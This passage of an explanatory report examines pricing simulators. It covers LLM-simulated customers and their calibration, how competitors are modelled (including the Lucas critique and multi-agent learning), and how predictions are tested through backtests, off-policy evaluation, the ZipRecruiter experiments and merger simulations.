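The baselines use embeddings, which are lists of numbers computed from text or images so that similar items get similar numbers. The better baseline estimates the probability of a purchase from the price and the embeddings of the product and the profile, without asking a language model whether anyone would buy. The calibrated simulator's CRPS was about 5% lower than this baseline's, but without calibration the language model had no advantage.

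The predicted range of outcomes was also inaccurate. If a simulator's distributions are right, 10% of actual sales figures should fall below its 10th percentile, 50% below its median, and so on. For the calibrated simulator, the largest gap between the actual and correct percentages averaged 30 percentage points. A seller who wants to protect revenue in the worst 25% of outcomes needs an accurate estimate of where that 25% begins. One likely cause of the error is that a binomial distribution treats customers as independent, while a cold week or a popular advertisement affects many of them at once.

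These tests measured forecasts, not what-if predictions, because they used the prices H&M had chosen. Huang and Wang also ran a pricing experiment, in which a simulator fitted to about 73 sales observations chose prices that earned over 90% of the best possible revenue. To score those prices, they needed to know how many trousers would have sold at each one, which sales records don't show. They therefore fitted a calibrated simulator to 60 products and treated it as the real market. They used it to generate artificial sales for 25 more products, then fitted a second simulator of the same kind to a small sample of those sales. The second simulator set prices for the remaining 15 products, and the first scored them.

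The result shows that the method needs fewer than three observations per product when its assumptions are true, but not how well the prices would do with real shoppers. Both simulators use GPT-5-mini's purchase probabilities, so if the model badly misjudges how customers react to a discount, the "real" market contains the same mistake and the score doesn't fall. Earning over 90% of the best revenue is also less impressive than it sounds, because prices near the best one often earn almost as much. In the drinks shop's first table, picking one of the five prices at random would earn 95% of the best revenue on average.

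### Prompts that change more than the price

In *The Challenge of Using LLMs to Simulate Human Behavior*, Gui and Toubia (2025) argue that a language model's answers are flawed because changing only the price in a prompt also changes the rest of the situation the model simulates.

Researchers chose 40 supermarket products and varied each one's price from zero to twice the regular price. At each price, they asked gpt-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, to fill in a detail missing from the prompt. When the stated price was higher, the model gave higher prices for the customer's last purchase and for a competing product, and more days until the product expired. These are sensible guesses about a real shop, where cheap yoghurt may well be close to its expiry date, but in an experiment only the price is supposed to differ.

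This is the confounding from the shop's sales records in a new form. Pricing requires an answer to the question of what happens when the seller sets the price to $5, which statisticians write as

P(buy | do(price = $5))

The model may instead answer the question of what usually happens when the price is $5:

P(buy | price = $5)

In the drinks shop, the answer to the first question is 100 sales a week, and the answer to the second is 104 because the owner used to charge $5 in busy weeks. Language models learn mostly from text about sellers who choose their prices for a reason, so Gui and Toubia think a model will tend to answer the second question.

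To see whether this mattered, the researchers surveyed a representative sample of about 1,000 people in the US about the same products at random prices. People's average demand curve sloped downwards, as expected. The simulated curve was an upside-down U. As the price rose from a low level, simulated shoppers became more likely to buy, then less likely. The curve kept this shape when the researchers excluded the price of zero, which is probably rare in the model's training data. On the rising part of such a curve, a pricing agent would find that raising the price increased both sales and profit margin.

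Putting the missing details in the prompt helps only partly. Adding demographic profiles moved the simulated curve closer to the human one, but a gap remained. When the researchers also stated a competing product's price in a test with Coca-Cola, simulated shoppers bought Coca-Cola if it cost no more than the competitor and refused if it cost more. Real shoppers often don't check the other price, and some prefer Coca-Cola. In another test, the researchers increased the number of personal details in steps from 14 to 30. The error fell and then rose, perhaps because the model gave too much weight to details that shoppers would ignore.

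Gui and Toubia's remedy is to tell the model about the experiment. Their revised prompt states that the price is drawn at random from a given range, and that the customer sees one price and doesn't know it is random. They call this unblinding, because researchers normally keep the people in an experiment "blind" to its design. They expect it to help because, if one prompt can stand for two questions with different correct answers, no model can answer both correctly, however capable it is.

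Unblinding reduced the error for every model tested, from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.1, by between 1% and more than 60%. For gpt-4o-mini, the average gap between simulated and human purchase probabilities fell from 0.532 to 0.397, which is still a very large error. The original prompt did worse than answering 50% every time, which could never be wrong by more than 0.5. The revised prompt also changes the model's role from a customer to an expert in predicting customers, so some of the improvement may come from the new role.

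Training on human answers helped far more. Gui and Toubia fine-tuned (further trained) gpt-4o-mini on survey answers about three groups of products and tested it on a fourth. The error fell to 0.134 with the original prompt and to 0.113 when they used the unblinded prompt for both training and testing. The choice of prompt mattered more when the training data also included unrelated Amazon purchase records, which contained no cases of people deciding not to buy. The error was then 0.233 with the original prompt throughout and 0.120 with the unblinded one.

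The prompts in the H&M test list all the candidate prices together, which may make the model less likely to treat each price as coming from a different shop. But the prompts omit how the prices were chosen, so the ambiguity remains.

### Comparing willingness to pay

The survey that Gui and Toubia used as a benchmark asked people what they would buy without requiring them to buy anything. A study by Sebastian Oetzel and Tobias Maiberger for the *Journal of Marketing Analytics*, described in *AI-generated shoppers can give misleading pricing estimates, study finds* (Nordqvist, 2026), used a stricter human benchmark for four consumer products. Each participant named the most they would pay, and a randomly drawn price could then decide whether they bought the product. In the usual version of this method, a person buys at the drawn price if it is no higher than the price they named. Naming too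 high a price risks overpaying and naming too low a price risks missing a good purchase, so people do best to name the most they would really pay.

The researchers then asked OpenAI's GPT models for comparable answers, using synthetic respondents matched to the participants' characteristics. The average synthetic willingness to pay was about 86% above the human figure for a chocolate product, about 3% above it for a glass bottle, and below it for earplugs.

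An 86% error would leave the drinks shop with no sales. Its demand line, Q = 200 − 20p, matches 200 customers whose maximum prices are spread evenly between $0 and $10. Raising every maximum by 86% would spread them between $0 and $18.60, and the simulator would recommend a price of $10.30, which is more than any of the real customers would pay.

The spread of the synthetic customers' maximum prices also has to be right, not just the average. Suppose their maximum prices also average $5 but lie between $3 and $7. Between those prices, predicted sales are 350 − 50p, and the most profitable price appears to be $4.50. The real shop would make $275 at that price, compared with $320 at $6. The glass bottle had a similar problem, because its synthetic average was close to the human one but the answers were spread differently, which led to different pricing results.

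Earlier in the year, Oetzel and Maiberger had reported a simpler pattern in a conference paper, where two experiments found that AI-based estimates were too high, according to the summary in Fulda University of Applied Sciences' *Two contributions by Prof Dr Sebastian Oetzel* (2026). If the estimates were always too high, a seller could scale them down, but this would make the earplug estimate worse. Some of the original prompts included a price range that the human participants had not seen, and removing it changed the estimates substantially without consistently bringing them closer to the human answers. The researchers also used different GPT versions for different products, so we can't tell from the results whether chocolate is harder to simulate than glass bottles.

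Synthetic answers are often too similar to one another. *LLMs Reproduce Human Purchase Intent via Semantic Similarity Elicitation of Likert Ratings* (2025) reviews earlier studies in which models gave numerical ratings directly, and the ratings clustered around typical answers. The paper's own method has the model write a short reply in ordinary words, then converts the reply into ratings by comparing its meaning with reference statements. Popular AI (2026), in *Can AI predict what customers will buy?*, reports that this method reached roughly 90% of the reliability of human surveys, across 57 surveys of personal-care products with 9,300 human responses. This is encouraging for a company choosing which product idea to develop, but the surveys measured stated interest, which doesn't show how many people would stop buying if the price rose.

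A seller also can't check a synthetic survey's accuracy by running it again. Jahn, Klinke, Guhl and Murr repeated a survey about plant-based meat in three weekly waves, with 21 synthetic datasets from ChatGPT, Qwen and Gemini and three samples of real people. *Consistently Wrong* (CRC TRR 190 Coffee Break, 2026) reports that the synthetic samples could become surprisingly good at reproducing their own earlier results without becoming as good at reproducing the results from real people.

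### Correcting synthetic answers with human ones

The best argument for simulated customers is that a small amount of human data can correct their predictions. Gui and Toubia cite an analysis of 70 US studies in which GPT-4's predicted effects had a correlation of 0.85 with the real effects but were systematically too large. Such predictions are informative but on the wrong scale, which calibration is designed to fix.

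Much of the evidence comes from conjoint analysis, a survey method in which people choose between products with different features and prices. An analyst can fit a logit model to the choices and estimate how much more customers will pay for a feature by dividing the utility it adds by the utility lost when the price rises by a dollar. If being chilled adds 0.3 to a drink's utility and each extra dollar subtracts 0.2, customers will pay $1.50 more for a chilled drink.

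Wang, Zhang and Zhang (2024), in *Large Language Models for Market Research*, developed a way to combine a human conjoint survey with synthetic answers. It saved between 24.9% and 79.8% of the data and cost, so a survey that would have needed 1,000 people would need only about 200 to 750. Replacing people with the model entirely saved nothing, because the synthetic answers were biased and collecting more of them didn't remove the bias. Wang and colleagues also proved that the combined estimate approaches the correct human answer as the human sample grows.

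*Agentic Economic Modeling* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to price elasticities. The method generates synthetic choices, uses a small human sample to learn how the model's choices differ from people's in each kind of task, and then estimates elasticities from the corrected choices with standard economic methods. In a conjoint study with millions of observations, correction using 10% of the human data significantly improved the estimates. This is probably the strongest result in favour of calibrated synthetic customers for pricing, because it concerns how demand responds to price and compares the estimates with a very large human study. However, 10% of millions of observations is far more data than most small sellers have, and survey respondents don't pay for what they choose.

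It is less clear how far a correction carries over to new products. *Using LLMs for Market Research* (Brand, Israeli and Ngwe, 2023) found that a language model's estimates of willingness to pay were sometimes comparable to human ones but often inaccurate. Fine-tuning on earlier surveys helped with new features, but the study found no such benefit for new product categories or new groups of customers. Gui and Toubia's fine-tuned model did work for unfamiliar groups of products, perhaps because all 40 products were everyday supermarket items and the survey asked about them in the same way, over the same range of relative prices.

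### Digital twins

A digital twin of a customer is a model built to answer as one particular person, or a close approximation of them, rather than as a general type of customer. *Your Reviews Replicate You* (2026) proposes having these twins take conjoint surveys in place of the customers they represent.

Giving a model more information about a person seems to help. *Augmenting Survey Data with Generative AI* (2026) estimated how much people would have to be paid to give up various digital and traditional goods. Adding rich personal data beyond demographics significantly improved the model's predictions, and fine-tuning improved them further. The prompting strategy made little difference, unlike in Gui and Toubia's tests, and accuracy varied between goods and between groups of people. *LLM Time Machines* reports that model valuations of digital goods were similar to those from US choice experiments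 between 2016 and 2024, in which people had a financial reason to answer honestly. Those goods may be an easy case, because the training data could have included published human valuations of some of them.

The largest field test involved about 330,000 customers of a bank. *A bank tested AI customer twins for marketing, with mixed lessons* (Nordqvist, 2026) describes how researchers at Columbia Business School and the consultancy Oliver Wyman used AI customer twins to help choose how to present two offers to each customer. Credit card conversions were 6% higher than with the bank's usual messages, and payroll-transfer conversions were 25% higher, both in relative terms.

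The bank experiment is better evidence than a survey because customers were making real decisions. But the credit card result was only marginally significant, and customers in the twin group also received more varied messages, which may account for some of the gain. The experiment also varied the messages and not the price, so a seller can't use its results to judge how well twins would predict the effect of a price rise. Oliver Wyman funded the research and employs its first 12 authors. In separate Columbia research, twins built from extensive survey answers did only modestly better than a simpler model based on demographics.

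## Representing competitors inside the simulator

When a shop raises its price, some of the customers it loses buy from another seller instead, so its sales depend on what other sellers charge. Suppose the drinks shop has a rival across the street, and its average weekly sales are

Q = 200 − 30p + 10r

where p is the shop's price and r is the rival's. If both charge the same price, this reduces to the old formula, Q = 200 − 20p.

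Both shops currently charge $4.50, which earns the owner $275 a week, and she is considering $6. If the rival matches her, she will sell 80 drinks and earn $320. If it stays at $4.50, she will sell 65 and earn $260, less than she earns now, and her best price would be about $5.08. The simulator's recommendation therefore depends on its simulated competitor, the rule or algorithm that stands in for the rival.

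| What the rival does | Its price if the shop charges $6 | Shop's profit at $6 | Shop's best price | Profit at that price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stays at $4.50 | $4.50 | $260 | $5.08 | $285 |
| Follows half of each change from $4.50 | $5.25 | $290 | $5.45 | $298 |
| Undercuts by 10 cents | $5.90 | $316 | $5.98 | $316 |
| Matches | $6.00 | $320 | $6.00 | $320 |

### Leaving rivals out

A simulator that leaves out competitors needs only the seller's own prices and sales, but it still relies on an assumption about rivals. If the rival matched the owner's prices while she was collecting her records, the slope of −20 already includes the effect of that matching. The simulator can predict her sales at a new price if the rival keeps behaving as it did, but that condition isn't stated anywhere in the model.

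Some sellers leave rivals out because they lack the data. *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge* (2022) describes a petrol station whose software constantly records the station's own prices, while the manager has to check nearby stations' prices from time to time. The paper studies an algorithm that estimates demand as if the station were a monopoly, even though its sales depend on rivals' prices. That error can grow if the seller keeps refitting the model to its own results.

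### Holding rival prices fixed

A slightly more complex simulator takes rivals' current prices as an input and holds them constant. A seller can use it to work out what to charge today, given those prices.

The effect of a price change can depend heavily on competitors' prices. Chicago Booth's *Bargain-Hunting Households Can Beat Inflation* describes a study of cinema discounts by Jean-Pierre Dubé and colleagues. When a cinema farther from the customer raised its discount from 40% to 60%, its sales rose by 2 to 3 percentage points if the nearer cinema offered no discount, but by less than 1 point if the nearer cinema offered 20% off.

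Keeping rival prices fixed makes most sense for a small seller in a large market. *Parameter-Adaptive Dynamic Pricing* (2025) assumes that one seller's price changes don't affect the distribution of market prices. That assumption is plausible for one of 500 sellers of phone cases, but less so for one of two drinks shops on a street.

The seller also has to know how rivals' prices affect its own sales, which it can't learn if the prices always moved together. Suppose the owner's records show 120 sales when both shops charged $4 and 100 when both charged $5. These three formulas all fit perfectly:

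- Q = 200 − 20p
- Q = 200 − 30p + 10r
- Q = 200 − 50p + 30r

If a seller charges $6 and her rival stays at $4.50, the three models predict that she will sell 80, 65 and 35 units, for profits of $320, $260 and $140. Randomising her own price won't help her choose between the models if the rival matches every change, because their prices would never differ.

Fisher, Gallino and Li (2016), in *Competition-Based Dynamic Pricing in Online Retailing*, studied a large Chinese online retailer, where some prices had followed rivals' prices too closely to separate the effect of its own prices on sales from the effect of theirs. They randomised the retailer's prices for 15 baby bottles for 30 days and tracked four rivals' prices and stock. They couldn't see the rivals' sales, but days when a product was out of stock at one retailer helped them estimate where its customers would go instead. One important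 rival followed only 11 of the retailer's 91 price increases and 9 of its 75 cuts, so the two sellers' prices moved separately often enough to measure both effects.

The researchers then used their demand model to choose the best responses to rivals' prices. In a five-week live test, revenue rose 11% relative to comparison groups, while the margin stayed above the retailer's target. This is good evidence that a seller can do well by treating rivals' current prices as given. However, five weeks may be too short for rivals to notice the new strategy and change their own.

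### Rivals that follow rules

A rule-based competitor lets a seller test a pricing strategy over many rounds. The seller needs to know the rival's rule or guess it from the rival's past prices. The simulator can then estimate, for example, how much the seller would earn over a year against a rival that always undercuts it.

*An Interactive Platform to Simulate Dynamic Pricing Competition on Online Marketplaces*, by Serth, Podlesny and colleagues, describes a simulator with several rivals that follow fixed rules. One always charges the lowest price, one charges the second lowest, and one never changes its price. A "two-bound" seller undercuts the cheapest rival until the price reaches a floor, then raises its price back to its maximum. When two of these sellers compete, prices repeatedly fall in small steps and then rise sharply.

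In a 20-minute run with six sellers, the two-bound strategy made a profit of 1,449, always being cheapest made 818, and a machine-learning strategy made 1,826. The machine-learning seller used the current state of the market to estimate the chance of a sale at each price, then chose the price with the highest expected short-term profit, so it too treated rivals' prices as fixed. The ranking could change with different customers or opponents, and Serth and colleagues call for tests against other data-driven sellers.

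Fixed rules can also be too easy to beat. Bichler and colleagues tested one agent against a rule that undercut its opponent's last price. The agent learned to return to the maximum price every five periods and then lower its price in steps, ahead of the rule. It had the lower price in 78% of periods and took 84.3% of the two sellers' combined earnings. In the drinks shop, a rival that always undercuts by 10 cents follows the owner up to $5.90 when she charges $6, so an agent trained against it would learn to raise prices.

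Asking other people to write the opponents can make them less predictable. *Dynamic Pricing and Learning with Competition* (2018) reports a contest between eight pricing algorithms, each of which received its own sales and its rivals' past prices. Every simulation included all 28 pairings and one market with all eight sellers, each lasting 1,000 periods. A seller can use such a contest to test its strategy against a range of opponents, although its real competitors may behave differently from all of them.

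### Estimating how rivals react

If a seller has a long record of its own and a rival's prices, it can estimate a reaction function, which predicts the rival's price from the seller's. A simple one for the drinks shop is

r = 4.50 + k(p − 4.50)

where k is the share of a price change that the rival follows. It is 0 for a rival that stays at $4.50 and 1 for a rival that matches. Putting this into the sales formula gives a slope of −30 + 10k, so each extra dollar on the owner's price loses between 20 and 30 sales. Charging $6 earns more than $4.50 only if k is above 0.25.

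Confounding can distort k too. If both shops raise their prices in heatwaves, for example, the owner may estimate a k of 1 even if the rival has never looked at her price. Random price changes like those at the Chinese retailer avoid this.

### The Lucas critique

Even an accurate reaction function describes only how the rival reacted to the seller's old pricing policy, and the rival may react differently to a new one. Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, after Robert Lucas, whose 1976 paper *Econometric Policy Evaluation* made the argument about models of the whole economy.

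Governments were using those models to predict the effects of new economic policies. The models contained fixed numbers for how people's spending, investment and wages responded to events. Lucas argued that these numbers came from people's decisions, which depended on what they expected the government to do. If the government changed its policy, people would eventually change their expectations and decisions, and the old numbers would no longer apply. He accepted that the models forecast well in the short term, but argued that this was no evidence that they could compare policies. In the reaction function above, k is the same kind of number, and the owner's pricing policy corresponds to the government's economic policy.

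For example, suppose the rival can't tell in advance which weeks will be busy, but has noticed that the owner charges $5 in busy weeks and $4 in quiet ones. It copies her price because that price is a clue about demand, so k really is 1. The owner then hands pricing over to software that charges $6 every week. Her price no longer indicates demand, so the rival has no reason to copy it. If the rival settles at $4.50, she will earn $260 a week instead of the predicted $320. She couldn't have discovered this problem by collecting more records under the old policy.

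Van Heerde, Dekimpe and Putsis (2004), in *Marketing Models and the Lucas Critique*, argue that the critique matters when people are aware of a change, have a reason to respond and are able to do so. They were writing mainly about consumers, but the same conditions make sense for rivals. In one of their examples, which meets all three conditions, the leading Dutch supermarket chain, Albert Heijn, cut the prices of more than 1,000 products by up to 30% in October 2003. Almost all its major competitors followed within a day. A reaction function fitted to ordinary weekly promotions would be a poor guide to how rivals respond to such a cut.

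Some old estimates are still useful despite the critique. Van Heerde and colleagues cite a review that found virtually no evidence that the critique mattered in practice, even for large changes in economic policy. A rival may never notice a 20-cent change to one product. Old estimates are more likely to mislead when a price change is large, visible and lasting. The critique also applies to experiments, because rivals may ignore a month of random price changes but respond to a permanent cut.

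One option is to let k depend on the pricing policy, for example by estimating it separately for periods with few and many promotions. But as van Heerde and colleagues point out, this assumes that the relationship between policy and response will hold under untried policies. Another option is to model the rival's aims. Ailawadi, Kopalle and Neslin (2005) took this approach in *Predicting Competitive Response to a Major Policy Change*, which studied Procter & Gamble's "value pricing", a move away from promotions in the early 1990s. They estimated demand from earlier data and used game theory to predict how competitors and retailers would respond.

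To do the same, the drinks shop's owner would need to know the rival's costs, demand and goal. Suppose the rival also pays $2 a drink, has a matching sales formula and wants to maximise its own profit. If the owner charges p, the rival's best price is 4.33 + p/6. It would therefore respond to $6 by charging $5.33, and the owner would earn about $293. If the shops kept responding to each other, both would end up charging $5.20 and earning about $307 each. This is the competitive price, or Nash equilibrium, at which neither shop gains by changing only its own price in a single round.

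### Rivals that learn

Developers can also train several simulated sellers together, so that each learns to respond to the others. This doesn't need records of real rivals' prices, but it does need a demand model that covers every seller, and assumptions about each seller's costs and goal. The simulator can show what prices such sellers might reach under those assumptions, but not what a particular rival will do next week. An agent trained against one rival may also fail against another.

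*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing in Supply Chains*, the 2025 study with the LightGBM demand model, shows how much a simulator's results depend on its assumptions. In its simulation, four sellers with the same five products compete for 104 weeks. The demand model is based on one British giftware retailer's records from 2009 to 2011, which can't be used to estimate how many customers a seller loses when a competitor undercuts it. When all four sellers followed fixed rules, such as charging 1% to 5% less than the average competitor, their average revenue was £22,817. When all four used a learning algorithm called MADQN, it was £997,669, about 44 times as much.

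The demand model probably explains much of this gap. Its price elasticity was only −0.072, so a 10% price rise would reduce sales by less than 1%. The study reports that several of the learning agents exploited this by raising prices. Unless sales also grew, earning 44 times the revenue would require prices at least 44 times as high, and the retailer's records can't show how customers would respond to such prices. The result is therefore weak evidence that learning agents would beat simple rules in a real market.

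The study also measures how close the sellers are to a Nash equilibrium, but its formula uses only the average size of recent price changes. Two drinks shops that charged $9 every week would get a perfect score, even though either could earn much more by cutting its price.

Amma (2026), in *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Pricing*, built a market with three sellers, again using one retailer's records. A model fitted to those records predicts demand, and a softmax rule divides it between the sellers. In its usual form, this is the logit formula without the option of buying nothing:

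s_i = exp(−βx_i) / Σ_j exp(−βx_j)

where x is a seller's price and β controls how strongly customers prefer the cheapest. Amma set β to 10. If x is the price divided by a common reference price, a seller that charges 10% less than two equal rivals gets 58% of the market. With a β of 1, it would get only 36%. How much a seller gains by undercutting is therefore a choice made by the designer, and one retailer's sales can't show whether it is realistic.

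Amma also set each product's unit cost at 70% of its selling price, so

profit = pQ − 0.7pQ = 0.3pQ

and the price that maximises profit is always the one that maximises revenue. In a real shop, cutting the price of a drink doesn't make it cheaper to buy from the supplier. If the owner and her rival always charged the same price, Amma's rule would recommend $5, where revenue peaks, when the most profitable price is $6.

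The cost rule also casts doubt on Amma's explanation for the slightly negative average profit of an algorithm called MASAC. Amma attributes it to overly aggressive pricing, but if every sale earns 30% of its price, no positive price can cause a loss. The negative figure may instead come from the way the profits were scaled, or from the random noise Amma added to demand, if that noise sometimes pushed sales below zero.

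The best algorithm, MAPPO, had an average profit score of 0.91, compared with 0.79 for the runner-up, but its results had a standard deviation of 0.72 across ten training runs, so the difference could easily be due to chance. Amma's equations also give two different objectives for the sellers, the average profit of all three and each seller's own profit, so it is unclear which they were trying to maximise. In the drinks market, the two shops charge $6 if they maximise their average profit and $5.20 if each maximises its own. A high average profit in such a simulator could therefore mean that the sellers have learned to compete well, or that their training rewarded them for acting as one firm.

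## Testing whether the simulator's predictions are right

The usual first check on a pricing simulator is a backtest. The seller fits the model to some of its sales records, then compares the model's predictions with the records it held back. A backtest can reveal different things depending on whether those records cover later weeks, other products or other prices.

### Holding back weeks, products and prices

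Before the drinks shop's owner started tossing a coin, she charged $4 in quiet weeks and $5 in busy ones, and confounding gave her the mistaken line Q = 164 − 12p. Suppose she fits that line to one year of records and tests it on the next, still setting prices the same way. The line predicts 116 sales at $4 and 104 at $5, which match the averages she finds. But the true line for an average week, Q = 200 − 20p, predicts 120 and 100, so her line's predictions for an average week are off by 4 drinks at both prices.

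If weekly sales at any one price have a standard deviation of 15 drinks, the typical error is 14.5 drinks for the wrong line and 15 for the right one. The owner would therefore pick the wrong line, and ten more years of the same habit would make her more confident in it.

A backtest can also look good because it measures something easy to predict. The choice model in Shen and Jaillet's hotel study had an average error of $2.30, which is less than 2% of the revenue from a typical booking but about 12% of the revenue from cancellations and changes, the part the model had to predict.

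Holding back whole products is a harder test, because the model has no sales of those products to learn from. Huang and Wang tested their simulated H&M customers this way. It is the right test for a retailer that wants to forecast sales of new products, but if the retailer set all its prices in the same way, the data on the held-back products have the same confounding as the rest.

Testing a model on prices held back from the fitting data comes closer to what a seller wants to know. Iyer's test fitted models to price cuts of up to 40% and had them predict the effect of a 60% cut, which exposed demand curves with the wrong shape. But this kind of test can miss confounding. Suppose the owner also charged $4.50 in ordinary weeks, when demand was neither high nor low, and sold 110 drinks. A line fitted only to her $4 and $5 weeks predicts 164 − 54 = 110, so it passes the test even though its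 slope is wrong.

### Checking the predicted range

If a simulator predicts a range of possible sales, the seller can also check whether the range is calibrated, meaning that an 80% range contains actual sales in about 80% of weeks.

Calibration is useful if the seller cares about bad weeks, but it is a weak test of the price effect. The mistaken line's range can be perfectly calibrated while the owner keeps her old habit. At $6, the line predicts 92 sales with a standard deviation of 15, which gives an 80% range of 73 to 111. Real sales at $6 average 80, so about two-thirds of weeks would still fall inside that range. After only a month or two at $6, she could easily blame the misses on bad luck.

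### Reweighting old prices

Off-policy evaluation estimates what a new pricing policy would have earned, using records from an old one. It needs no demand curve. Instead, the seller gives more weight to the weeks in which the old policy happened to charge what the new policy would have charged:

estimated profit = (1/n) × Σ [π(pᵢ | xᵢ) / μ(pᵢ | xᵢ)] × Rᵢ

Here n is the number of recorded weeks, pᵢ is the price in week i, xᵢ is what the seller knew about that week, and Rᵢ is the profit. The old policy chose that price with probability μ, and the new one would choose it with probability π. Statisticians call this the Horvitz–Thompson estimator.

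In the owner's coin-toss records, μ is one half for both prices. To evaluate charging $5 every week, she gives each $5 week a weight of 2 and each $4 week a weight of 0, and gets an estimated weekly profit of $300. To evaluate her old habit, she gives a weight of 2 to quiet weeks at $4 and busy weeks at $5, and 0 to the rest, and gets $272. So without running another test, she has learned that the habit was costing her $28 a week compared with a constant $5. She can also check her simulator against these records, since its mistaken line predicts a profit of $312 at a constant $5, which is $12 too high.

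The method fails at $6. No recorded week has that price, so μ is zero and calculating the weight would require dividing by zero. Software that adds up the matching weeks would report a profit of $0.

Rarely charged prices are nearly as bad. If the owner had a 1% chance of charging $6 each week, every week at $6 would get a weight of 100. Over 100 weeks, there is a 37% chance that $6 never came up, and the estimate would then be $0. If it came up twice, the estimate would be around $640, but the true figure is $320. Dividing by the total weight instead of n stops these swings, but the estimate then rests on one or two weeks of sales.

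A common refinement, the doubly robust estimator, starts from the simulator's prediction and uses reweighted records to correct its errors. This helps at prices the seller has charged. The owner has no records at $6, so the estimator would return the simulator's prediction unchanged. On Tmall, Liu and colleagues handled this more bluntly by giving no credit for prices far from any in their logs.

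The seller also has to know how likely the old policy was to choose each price. If the owner ran the calculation on her original records and assumed that she had chosen between $4 and $5 at random, she would estimate that always charging $5 would earn $312, because all her $5 weeks were busy ones.

### Trying the price on customers

Of these checks, only a live price test can produce evidence about a price the seller has never charged. It also prevents confounding if the seller assigns the prices at random.

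| Test of the mistaken line | Predicted sales | Actual average sales |
|---|---|---|
| Later weeks under the old habit | 116 at $4, 104 at $5 | 116 at $4, 104 at $5 |
| Weeks with prices set by coin toss | 116 at $4, 104 at $5 | 120 at $4, 100 at $5 |
| Random weeks at $6 | 92 | 80 |

The difficulty is noise. The owner wants to know whether a $1 rise loses 20 drinks or 12, a difference of 8, while sales vary by 15 from week to week. The standard formula for the number of weeks needed at each price is

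n = 2 × 15² × (1.96 + 0.84)² / 8² ≈ 56

The 1.96 limits the chance of a false alarm to 5%, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a real difference. One shop would need more than two years to collect 56 weeks of data at each price, while a chain with 112 similar shops could collect the same amount in a week.

Testing at $6 is quicker because the two lines are further apart there. The prediction is wrong by 12 drinks, which the owner could detect in about 13 weeks. Finding out whether $6 is more profitable than $5 takes much longer. The true gain is $20 a week, but weekly profit has a standard deviation of $45 at $5 and $60 at $6, so she would need about 110 weeks at each price. A small seller can therefore learn fairly quickly that its simulator is wrong, but may never learn from tests alone which of two decent prices is more profitable.

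### Predicted and actual revenue at ZipRecruiter

In *Personalized Pricing and Consumer Welfare*, Dubé and Misra (2023) ran one experiment to fit a demand model and a second to check its recommendations. They worked with ZipRecruiter, an online recruitment company that charged small employers $99 a month.

In September 2015, ZipRecruiter showed each of the 7,867 prospective customers who reached its payment page a price picked at random from ten between $19 and $399. The share who subscribed was 24% at $99, 18% at $199 and 11% at $399. Serving another customer costs ZipRecruiter almost nothing, so revenue is a good stand-in for profit.

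Dubé and Misra fitted a logit model in which both the appeal of the service and the sensitivity to price depended on what an employer had said when registering, such as its location and the benefits it offered. Those answers produced 133 variables, enough for the model to overfit badly, so they used LASSO, a method that drops variables that add little to the fit. They repeated the fit 100 times with different random weights on the employers to see how much the predictions changed.

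They also ran an ordinary backtest on a random 10% of the customers. For 76.9% of them, the model correctly predicted whether they would subscribe. This was a far weaker test than the second experiment, because only about 23% of people subscribed across the ten prices, so guessing that nobody would subscribe would have scored about 77%.

The model's best single price was $327, with predicted revenue of $39.01 per prospective customer, compared with $25.09 at $99. Its best personalised prices ranged from $126 to $6,292, and about a quarter of them were above $399, the highest price tested. ZipRecruiter's managers capped them at $499, mainly because they feared annoying customers and partly because they didn't want to go far beyond the data. They also chose $249 instead of $327 as the single price to test.

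From late October to mid-November, new customers were randomly split between $99, $249 and the capped personalised prices.

| | $99 | $249 | Personalised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers | 1,360 | 1,430 | 2,485 |
| Predicted share subscribing | 26% | 15% | 14% |
| Actual share subscribing | 23% | 15% | 15% |
| Predicted revenue per customer | $25.50 | $38.37 | $41.05 |
| Actual revenue per customer | $22.57 | $37.79 | $41.59 |
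| 95% interval for actual revenue | $20.36–$24.77 | $33.15–$42.42 | $37.49–$45.70 |

The predictions for the two new policies were within 2% of what happened. The largest error was at $99, where the model overestimated revenue by 13%, even though this was the price ZipRecruiter knew best. As a result, the model understated the benefit of switching from $99. It implied that moving to $249 would raise revenue by about 50%, but the actual increase was about 67%.

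The test was less conclusive about personalisation. Personalised prices earned $3.80 more per customer than charging everyone $249, but the difference was not statistically significant at the usual 5% level (p = 0.069).

The second experiment also tested the model's uncertainty estimates. Two simpler ways of fitting the model gave ranges for the subscription rate that were much too narrow, while the repeated fits gave ranges closer to the variation in the real results.

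This is strong evidence that a demand model fitted to random prices can predict the results of a new pricing policy a month or two later. But $249 was one of the ten prices in the first experiment, and the personalised prices went at most $100 beyond the tested range. Nobody tested the $6,292 price or any other price above $499.

### Predicting prices after a merger

A simulator that includes competitors also has to predict what they will charge. The best evidence on this comes from mergers, because economists have long simulated how mergers will change prices and can compare their predictions with the prices that followed.

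Suppose the two drinks shops, each with the sales formula Q = 200 − 30p + 10r, both charge $5.20 and now plan to merge. An economist who knows the formula but not the shops' costs assumes that $5.20 is the competitive price. Each shop sells 96 drinks at that price, and $5.20 is its best price only if a drink costs it $2. With that cost, a single owner of both shops would charge $6, so the simulation predicts a price rise of about 15%.

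The prediction depends heavily on the assumption about how the shops compete. If they had already been keeping prices at $6 through tacit collusion, the merger would not change them, but the same method would infer a unit cost of $3.33 and predict a rise to $6.67.

Early studies checked one or two mergers each. *More Evidence on the Performance of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg, 2011) examined Procter & Gamble's purchase of Tambrands, a tampon maker. *Evidence on the Accuracy of Merger Simulations* (Weinberg and Hosken, 2013) studied two mergers, one in motor oil and one in breakfast syrup. The ranges below come from an early version of that paper. *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (Verboven, 2013) compared a prediction made during the investigation of a Swedish painkiller merger with prices over the following two years. More recently, *Enhancing the Merger Simulation Toolkit with ML/AI* (Chiang,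 Collison and colleagues, 2025) looked at the 2013 merger of American Airlines and US Airways.

| Merger | Simulated price rise | Measured price rise |
|---|---|---|
| Tampons | about 1% | at least 5% |
| Motor oil | usually under 5% | about 4% to 8% |
| Breakfast syrup | usually 5% to 20% | none |
| Swedish painkillers | up to 34% | 42% |
| US airlines | 1.45% (median) | 2.92% |

Even the painkiller simulation, which got the size of the increase roughly right, was wrong about who would raise prices. The published version of *Does Merger Simulation Work?* (Björnerstedt and Verboven, 2016) reports that the simulation predicted a larger rise for the smaller of the merging firms, which didn't happen. It also underestimated how much rivals would raise prices in response, and some raised them by more than 10%.

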